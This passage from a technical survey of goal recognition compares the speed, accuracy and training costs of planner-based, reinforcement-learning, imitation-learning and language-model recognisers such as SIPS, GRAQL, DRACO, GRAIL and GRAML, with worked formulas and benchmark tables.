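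The times are also hard to compare because SIPS and Bayesian IRL ran on different computers and in different programming languages. The number of states each method visited doesn't depend on the computer or the language. In Doors, Keys and Gems, it was about 2,100 for SIPS and 250,000 for Bayesian IRL, a ratio of 119. In Taxi, SIPS visited a seventh as many states as Bayesian IRL but took far longer, so it must have spent much more time on each state.

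A fairer speed comparison is with the recogniser that replans for every goal after each observation, because it ran on the same computer and used the same planning software as SIPS. On runs where the agent acted efficiently, it took 3.1 seconds per observation in Doors, Keys and Gems, compared with 0.7 for SIPS, and 381 seconds in Intrusion Detection, compared with 12. But it was generally more accurate. Three quarters of the way through these runs, it always ranked the true goal first, while SIPS did so between 67% and 100% of the time, depending on the domain.

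The timed tests also left out rejuvenation, a step that SIPS needs for badly inefficient or failed plans. It reintroduces discarded goals and replans from the point where a hypothesis stopped matching the observations. The run with the wasted key used rejuvenation, with 30 hypotheses per goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is hard to tune and can increase the running time, so an observer that has to recognise failures may take longer than the times in the table.

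Without that step, SIPS took between 0.7 and 6.6 seconds per observation. That is fast enough to follow someone stacking blocks slowly, but too slow for an agent that acts several times a second. In Intrusion Detection, it also needed over six minutes at the start to create plans for 200 hypotheses. Once Bayesian IRL has good policies for all the goals, it can reuse them for every agent in the same environment. At the speeds measured in Doors, Keys and Gems, it would have made up for its slow start after about 5,700 observations if its policies had been good enough to use.

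SIPS also depends on a reasonable guess about how the agent plans. In Block Words, its accuracy was 87% when it used the same method as the agent to estimate the distance to the goal. When only the agent switched to a much cruder method, accuracy fell to 43%. Switching SIPS to the cruder method too didn't help, with accuracy at 37%, which suggests that the agent's behaviour had become too erratic to interpret. On plans made by five people, whose planning methods were unknown, SIPS was right 73% of the time in Block Words and 79% in Doors, Keys and Gems.

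### When there are too many goals to list

The largest of these tests had 20 goals. A later version of SIPS, in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, handles hundreds by proposing goals as it runs. It also models the agent differently, as doing a fixed amount of search at each step to improve its estimates of the best actions. Testing every goal would still take work proportional to the number of goals.

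The experiments used a version of Block Words in which the agent could be spelling any English word of three to eight letters that the available blocks allowed. Depending on the blocks, there were between 145 and 807 such words.

People playing this game see "ink" and think of "pink" without going through a dictionary. The program does something similar with a table of which letters tend to follow which in common English words. After each action, it takes a partial word from the blocks and completes it in several ways to get new candidate goals. It then simulates how an agent would pursue each goal and gives more weight to those that explain the actions so far, correcting for how likely the program was to propose them.

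The second part matters because an obvious completion can be wrong. If the agent has built "ink" and then puts T on top of the P block, "pink" is still a natural completion, but it explains the agent's behaviour poorly because an agent spelling "pink" would have no reason to cover the P.

The program kept only 2 to 50 hypotheses in the experiments. Suppose there are 800 possible words, the agent takes ten actions, and each simulated step uses 100 units of search. Testing every word takes 800,000 units. If the program keeps ten hypotheses and proposes ten new ones after each action, it needs at most about 64,000 units, even if it simulates every new proposal from the beginning. In practice it can reuse many of those simulations. It was about as accurate as testing every word.

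The researchers also asked 100 people to guess the words. The program's guesses were closer to theirs than those of an exact calculation over all the words, and were closest when the program kept only two hypotheses. When the first few moves suggested the wrong word, both the people and the program tended to stick with it even after later moves counted against it.

Proposing goals this way requires some knowledge of which subgoals usually go together. For words, the program could learn this from published word frequencies. For a kitchen or an office, someone would first have to collect data on what people do there. If a goal rarely appears in that data, the program might not propose it until the agent has almost achieved it.

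## Does training a recogniser in advance make inference real-time?

Training a recogniser in advance can cut inference to a fraction of a second, as long as the candidate goals and the environment stay the same. The observer first learns how an agent would pursue each goal, then only has to compare the observed actions with what it has learned. The version of Bayesian IRL in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' tests worked this way, but it needed a full model of the environment and failed when there were too many states to sweep through. The recognisers below mostly learn by practising in a simulator or from recordings of other agents. Training them takes from a few seconds to many hours, and many need more training for each new goal.

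### One value table per goal

Leonardo Amado, Reuth Mirsky and Felipe Meneguzzi introduced goal recognition as reinforcement learning in 2022, with a program called GRAQL. For each candidate goal, GRAQL learns a table with the expected total reward, Q, for each action in each state. The program practises in the environment and corrects one entry after each move:

new Q(state, action) = old Q(state, action) + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state − old Q(state, action))

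This is Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. The learning rate, α, sets the size of each correction, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 1, all entries start at 0, and the program is practising for the left door of the hall. The first time it steps onto the door from a neighbouring square, the entry for that step changes from 0 to −0.5. The second time, the entry changes to −0.75, and with further repetitions it approaches the true value of −1. With more practice, accurate values spread back from the door to the rest of the hall. Each door has its own table, with 35 × 4 = 140 entries.

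To recognise a goal, GRAQL converts each table into a policy in which actions with higher values are more probable. As Elhadad and colleagues explain, it then measures how far the observed actions are from each policy, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the program gives each observed action a probability of 1, the divergence for one step is simply

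−log P(action | state, goal)

The goal with the smallest total is therefore the one with the highest likelihood. If the person in the hall first steps left, and β is 0.69 as before, the totals are 0.81 for the left door, 1.79 for the middle one and 2.20 for the right one. These correspond to the earlier likelihoods of 4/9, 1/6 and 1/9. Calculating those took nine route costs, whereas the program now only looks up stored values.

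Filling in a table through practice is slow. In a seven-by-seven grid, GRAQL needed about 200,000 visits to state–action pairs for each goal's values to settle. A table also can't represent continuous movement, so a designer has to divide a robot arm's positions into small cells, each with its own entries.

### Networks instead of tables

Neural networks can work with continuous positions directly. DRACO, the recogniser in *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization*, trains two networks for each goal. One, the actor, chooses actions, and the other, the critic, estimates how good each state is. The training reward is minus the distance to the goal. For recognition, DRACO mainly uses the actor, which gives an average action and a standard deviation for each state. One of its scores is

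z = |observed action − average action| / standard deviation

Suppose the policy for one goal moves a robot arm 2 cm to the left on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. If the arm moves 3 cm to the left, z is 2. DRACO averages z over the observations and assigns higher probabilities to goals with lower averages. A second score uses the difference between the observed action and one drawn at random from the policy.

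The researchers compared DRACO with GRAQL and with Ramírez and Geffner's planner-based method. The times and storage in the table are averages.

| Recogniser | Training | Storage | Time to recognise a goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner-based | None | Not reported | 2 seconds |
| GRAQL | 1,108 minutes | 3,190 MB | 0.1 seconds |
| DRACO | 13.5 minutes | 8 MB | 0.12 seconds |

DRACO trained faster partly because it used a graphics processor, while GRAQL used an ordinary processor. GRAQL also took 3.4 minutes to load each table before recognition could start. On these averages, DRACO would have to solve about 430 recognition problems for its training to save time overall, and GRAQL about 35,000. But an observer that needs an answer in a tenth of a second may find the training worthwhile much sooner, because nobody is waiting for an answer during training.

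These problems had only two to four candidate goals. In the grid problems, all three methods were perfect when given at least half of the agent's run. With a tenth of the run and two goals, DRACO always picked the right goal, while the planner-based method rated both goals equally likely every time. DRACO's advantage here may come from the test, because the observed agents had also learned by an actor-critic method and so may have tended to take the same routes as DRACO's policies. If an agent is equally likely to take any shortest route, a tie can be the right answer.

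The planner-based method did better in a grid with lava to avoid. With a tenth of the run visible, its F-score was 0.87, compared with 0.60 for DRACO and 0.56 for GRAQL. The F-score combines precision with recall (how often the recogniser finds the true goal), and a perfect score is 1.

### Learning an agent's habits

Policies trained by reinforcement learning describe efficient behaviour, but people also have habits. Elhadad and colleagues give the example of someone whose home has a grocery shop to the north-east and an office to the south-east. Walking east and then north gets this person to the shop as quickly as walking north and then east, but they always go north first, through a park. If they set off to the east, a recogniser that uses only distance rates the two destinations equally likely, while one that has learned their habits would favour the office.

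Their program, GRAIL, learns a policy for each goal from recordings of agents that were pursuing it. They tried three ways of training it:

- Behavioural cloning trains a network to predict the recorded action in each state. It took about 5 seconds per goal in a small grid.
- Generative adversarial imitation learning also practises in the environment, and trains a second network to distinguish the practice runs from the recorded ones. It took about 60 seconds.
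- Adversarial IRL learns a reward as well as a policy, and took about 240 seconds.

GRAQL took about 300 seconds per goal in the same grid. The third method still has to train a policy as its reward changes, but this training finishes before the observed agent appears. At recognition time, GRAIL only compares each observed action with the action each policy predicts, and chooses the goal whose policy has the smallest average squared difference. This takes less than a second per run on an ordinary processor.

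When the simulated agents had a habitual route, all three versions of GRAIL identified the goal every time after seeing 20% to 40% of the run, while GRAQL's F-score was only 0.3 to 0.5. When agents made pointless turns, with six candidate goals and 30% of the run visible, the behavioural cloning version of GRAIL scored 0.84, the other two versions scored 0.79 and 0.77, and GRAQL scored 0.57. GRAQL did better when agents took the shortest routes, there were few goals and only 10% of the run was visible. With four goals, it scored 0.72 and the best version of GRAIL scored 0.64.

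Behavioural cloning needed seven recordings per goal in the grid and 150 for a robot arm, all from agents whose goals were known. Collecting these is practical for a person the observer sees every day. For a newly met agent, the observer has to rely on other agents' habits, which could mislead it. If those agents usually walk east to get to the office, a stranger walking east to the shop would seem to be going to the office.

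### When the list of goals changes

*GRAML* (Shamir and Mirsky, 2025) describes a robot that recognises which dish in a recipe book a person is cooking. If someone adds a recipe, the robot has to prepare for a goal it has never seen. *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025) divides a recogniser's work into three phases to show where this preparation happens. In domain learning, the recogniser learns about the environment before it knows the candidate goals. Goal adaptation begins when a list of goals arrives or changes, and inference begins when the recogniser receives observations.

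GRAQL and DRACO do most of their computation during goal adaptation, because every new goal needs its own table or pair of networks. In Shamir and Mirsky's tests, DRACO took ten hours to prepare for five goals in a parking simulation, compared with 13.5 minutes in its developers' tests. GRAIL's training can be much shorter, but someone first has to record agents pursuing the new goal.

Training a single policy that takes the goal as an input can shorten adaptation. In the hall, the policy would receive the positions of both the person and a door, so the observer could add a fourth door without more training. GC-DRACO, a variant of DRACO, works this way. The table compares its accuracy with the original DRACO and two versions of GRAML. Each cell gives the accuracy after the first 30% of a run and after the whole run.

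| Environment | DRACO, one policy per goal | GC-DRACO, shared policy | GRAML, shared policy | GRAML, separate practice goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot arm | 90%; 98% | 86%; 98% | 82%; 90% | 79%; 88% |
| Parking | 100%; 95% | 54%; 54% | 54%; 85% | 93%; 92% |
| Maze with four rooms | 56%; 87% | 22%; 22% | 68%; 97% | 75%; 96% |
| Maze with an obstacle | 57%; 87% | 26%; 26% | 36%; 60% | 40%; 80% |

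GC-DRACO did almost as well as DRACO on the robot arm. In the other three environments, its accuracy was the same however much of the run it was given, which suggests that the shared policy had not learned to behave differently enough for different goals. The problems had about five candidate goals on average, so guessing would be right about 20% of the time. GC-DRACO avoids the computation that adaptation requires, but in the mazes it was only slightly more accurate than guessing.

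GRAML learns to judge whether two runs lead to the same goal. During domain learning, it trains policies for a set of practice goals and uses them to generate pairs of runs. A network converts each run into a list of numbers, and training moves the lists closer together if the runs have the same goal and further apart if they don't. The similarity of two runs is

similarity = exp(−sum of the differences between their numbers)

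If the network outputs (0.2, 0.9) for one run and (0.3, 0.7) for another, the differences add up to 0.3 and the similarity is 0.74. To prepare for a new goal, GRAML needs only an example run that reaches it. GRAML then compares the observed run with the examples for each goal and chooses the goal with the highest average similarity.

GRAML has nothing to compute during goal adaptation if an expert supplies the examples. Otherwise, one version generates them with a planner, which took about 75 seconds per goal in the grid environments. The other uses a shared policy, which took 36 seconds for a set of parking goals and 87 seconds for a set of robot-arm goals. All the recognisers that Shamir and Mirsky compared with GRAML exceeded a two-hour limit for goal adaptation.

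Inference took 0.03 seconds in the grids, 1.5 in the mazes, 2.2 in the parking simulation and 5.3 with the robot arm. At every update, GRAML shortens the example runs to match the length of the observed run, then converts them to numbers. Shortening them makes it more accurate, but converting them in advance could save time. A robot arm would often finish reaching before a five-second update was ready.

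A trained classifier can skip goal adaptation. GRNet, which Mattia Chiari and colleagues published in 2023, learns from a large set of solved recognition problems in one environment. According to Shamir and Mirsky, it can then handle any set of goals made up of the facts it was trained on. It needs a long training phase and a complete list of those facts, and that list is harder to provide when movement is continuous.

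Adapting a learned recogniser to a new environment usually takes more work than adding a new goal. If someone builds a wall across the hall, a planner only needs an updated description, but a learned recogniser has to be retrained, through more practice or on new recordings, unless its policies happen to generalise. Elhadad and colleagues did not test GRAIL under such changes and list them as an open problem.

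### Millions of combinations

A shared policy is most useful when there are too many possible goals to train for each one. Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, simulated four agents in two hidden teams of two. Each team stacked two, three or four of its own seven blocks in a particular order, which allows 42 + 210 + 840 = 1,092 stacks. There are six ways to assign the agents to the two teams, so the observer has to consider

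6 × 1,092² = 7,154,784

combinations after every step.

Given a candidate team and goal, the network estimates the probability of each observed action. A team's score doesn't depend on the other team's goal, so the program can score the teams separately and add the results. This takes at most 6 × 2 × 1,092 = 13,104 scores per step. The program also calculates the best total that each assignment of agents could still reach, and skips any assignment that can't enter the current top ten.

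With these shortcuts, the program built only ten complete combinations at the final step and always gave the same top answer as an exhaustive search. But it was only 2.4 to 2.9 times faster, because the exhaustive search already scored the teams separately and the shortcuts removed about 40% to 50% of that scoring.

The final answer was correct in all 20 test runs. When the agents made no random moves, the program took an average of 1.6 steps to identify the teams and 6.4 to identify both goals, but the runs lasted only 7.0 steps. However quickly the program ran, an observer would have had almost no time left to intervene.

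The network can evaluate any of the 1,092 stacks without further training. An eighth block would change its input size and add new actions, so it would need redesigning and retraining. Teams that shared blocks could also be harder to recognise. If one team waited for a block that the other was using, its actions would depend on both teams' goals, and adding separate scores could give the wrong answer.

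### Language models without special training

A language model needs no training on the particular environment or goals. Gusmão and colleagues gave four models a planning description, a list of candidate goals and some of an agent's actions. The models had to assign a probability to each goal and then explain their answer. The 1,879 problems came from four domains: stacking blocks, activities on a campus, deliveries by truck, and moving containers with cranes and robots. The problems had about 14 candidate goals on average.

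The researchers counted an answer as accurate if the true goal was among those tied for the highest probability. By this standard, a recogniser that always rated every goal equally likely would be 100% accurate without helping to identify the goal. They therefore also measured precision, which for each problem is 1/n if the true goal is among the n tied goals and 0 otherwise. With 14 goals, rating them all equally likely would give a precision of about 7%.

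In the table, each cell gives the result with 10% of the actions visible and then with all of them.

| Recogniser | Accuracy | Precision | Goals in the top tie | Seconds per problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landmarks | 45%; 99% | 39%; 89% | 1.3; 1.2 | 3.5; 2.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67%; 97% | 28%; 94% | 4.9; 1.3 | 134; 98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47%; 79% | 15%; 66% | 4.6; 1.3 | 16; 15 |
| GPT-4o | 44%; 45% | 16%; 32% | 4.1; 1.8 | 11; 9 |
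| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3%; 25% | 3%; 24% | 0.1; 0.3 | 499; 598 |

With a tenth of the actions visible, GPT-OSS-20B had the highest accuracy, but it usually returned several goals. The landmark method was less accurate and more precise, because it usually returned only one. With all the actions visible, GPT-OSS-20B was slightly more precise than the landmark method and almost as accurate. GPT-4o hardly improved when it was given more actions. Qwen 3.5-9B often returned no answer.

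GPT-5.4's accuracy varied widely between domains. With all the actions visible, it found the true goal in every campus problem and 96% of the delivery problems, but in only 54% of the container problems, which had the longest plans. GPT-OSS-20B and the landmark method both reached 93% on the container problems.

Some of the differences in speed come from hardware. OpenAI ran GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on its own servers, whereas Gusmão and colleagues ran the other two models on a single graphics card with 11 GB of memory. GPT-OSS-20B also generated about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4. GPT-OSS-20B could probably answer much faster on better hardware.

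None of the models was fast enough for an agent that takes one action per second. The block-stacking plans averaged about 15 actions, so the agent would finish about when GPT-5.4 gave its first answer. For slower activities, such as cooking a meal, a 15-second wait might be acceptable. Each answer from GPT-5.4 cost about two cents, so a new answer after each of 50 actions would cost about a dollar.

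The prompt may have made the task harder than necessary. It didn't state that some actions might be missing, so an incomplete sequence could look impossible, such as one where the agent put down a block it had never picked up. In one such case, GPT-OSS-20B rated all the goals equally likely. In another, Qwen 3.5-9B labelled the sequence impossible and gave no answer. The prompt also asked for probabilities before the explanation, so writing the explanation couldn't help a model choose. Stronger models have been released since these tests, so the accuracies and times are a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

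### A model proposes and a planner checks

Language models can also suggest goals that nobody has listed in advance. The system in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* takes one to three demonstrations of a household task and searches for a short program that describes the person's goal. One such program might be "put the utensils in the pot upright, in order of size". A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, proposes several programs. A planner scores how well each one explains the demonstrations, and the model uses the scores to revise its proposals. After a few rounds, the system keeps the program with the best score.

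Checking a program requires more than ordinary planning. A robot that only has to act can stop at the first plan that works. To judge whether a person's behaviour was sensible, the observer also has to consider what else the person could have done. The planner therefore lists several strategies for each program, such as putting a mug straight onto a coaster or first pulling the coaster closer. For each strategy, it samples many possible movements and combines their costs:

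F = −(1/β) × log(average of exp(−β × cost))

A movement that fails contributes 0 to the average. Suppose β is 1 and the planner samples four movements per strategy. For placing the mug directly, three movements have a cost of 2 and the fourth has a cost of 3, which gives an F of 2.17. For pulling the coaster closer, one movement has a cost of 1 and the other three fail, which gives an F of 2.39. The system rates direct placement as more sensible because its F is lower, even though the other strategy includes the movement with the lowest cost. The formula favours strategies that can succeed in many ways over those that rely on a single successful movement.

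The planner also checks whether each detail of a program is necessary. If only 5% of the efficient ways to put a mug on a coaster keep it upright the whole way, a person who keeps it upright probably means to. The demonstration is then about 20 times as probable under a program that requires this as under one that doesn't. To estimate such percentages, the planner must also sample movements for simpler versions of the task.

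All these checks bring back the cost of the forward problem, and multiply it:

movements = rounds × programs × demonstrations × strategies × versions of the task × samples

For example, 3 rounds of 10 programs, with 3 demonstrations, 4 strategies, 3 versions of the task and 100 samples, would require 108,000 simulated movements. The system runs many of them at once on a graphics processor and reuses stored movements when two programs lead to the same planning problem.

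The planner's checks improved the results. In two-dimensional tests of spatial tasks, programs inferred from three demonstrations worked in new scenes 59% of the time, compared with 22% when the model refined its proposals without the planner's scores. On four longer tasks demonstrated with a real robot arm, the programs worked in reconstructed new scenes 57% of the time with the scores and 10% without them. The system recovered the person's intention in three of the four tasks.

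The real-robot demonstrations lasted two to four minutes each, and the system analysed them only afterwards. A version that worked during a demonstration could reuse many of the sampled movements, because they depend on the starting scene rather than on the person's later actions. But whenever an action ruled out the leading programs, the system would have to wait while the model proposed new ones and the planner checked them.
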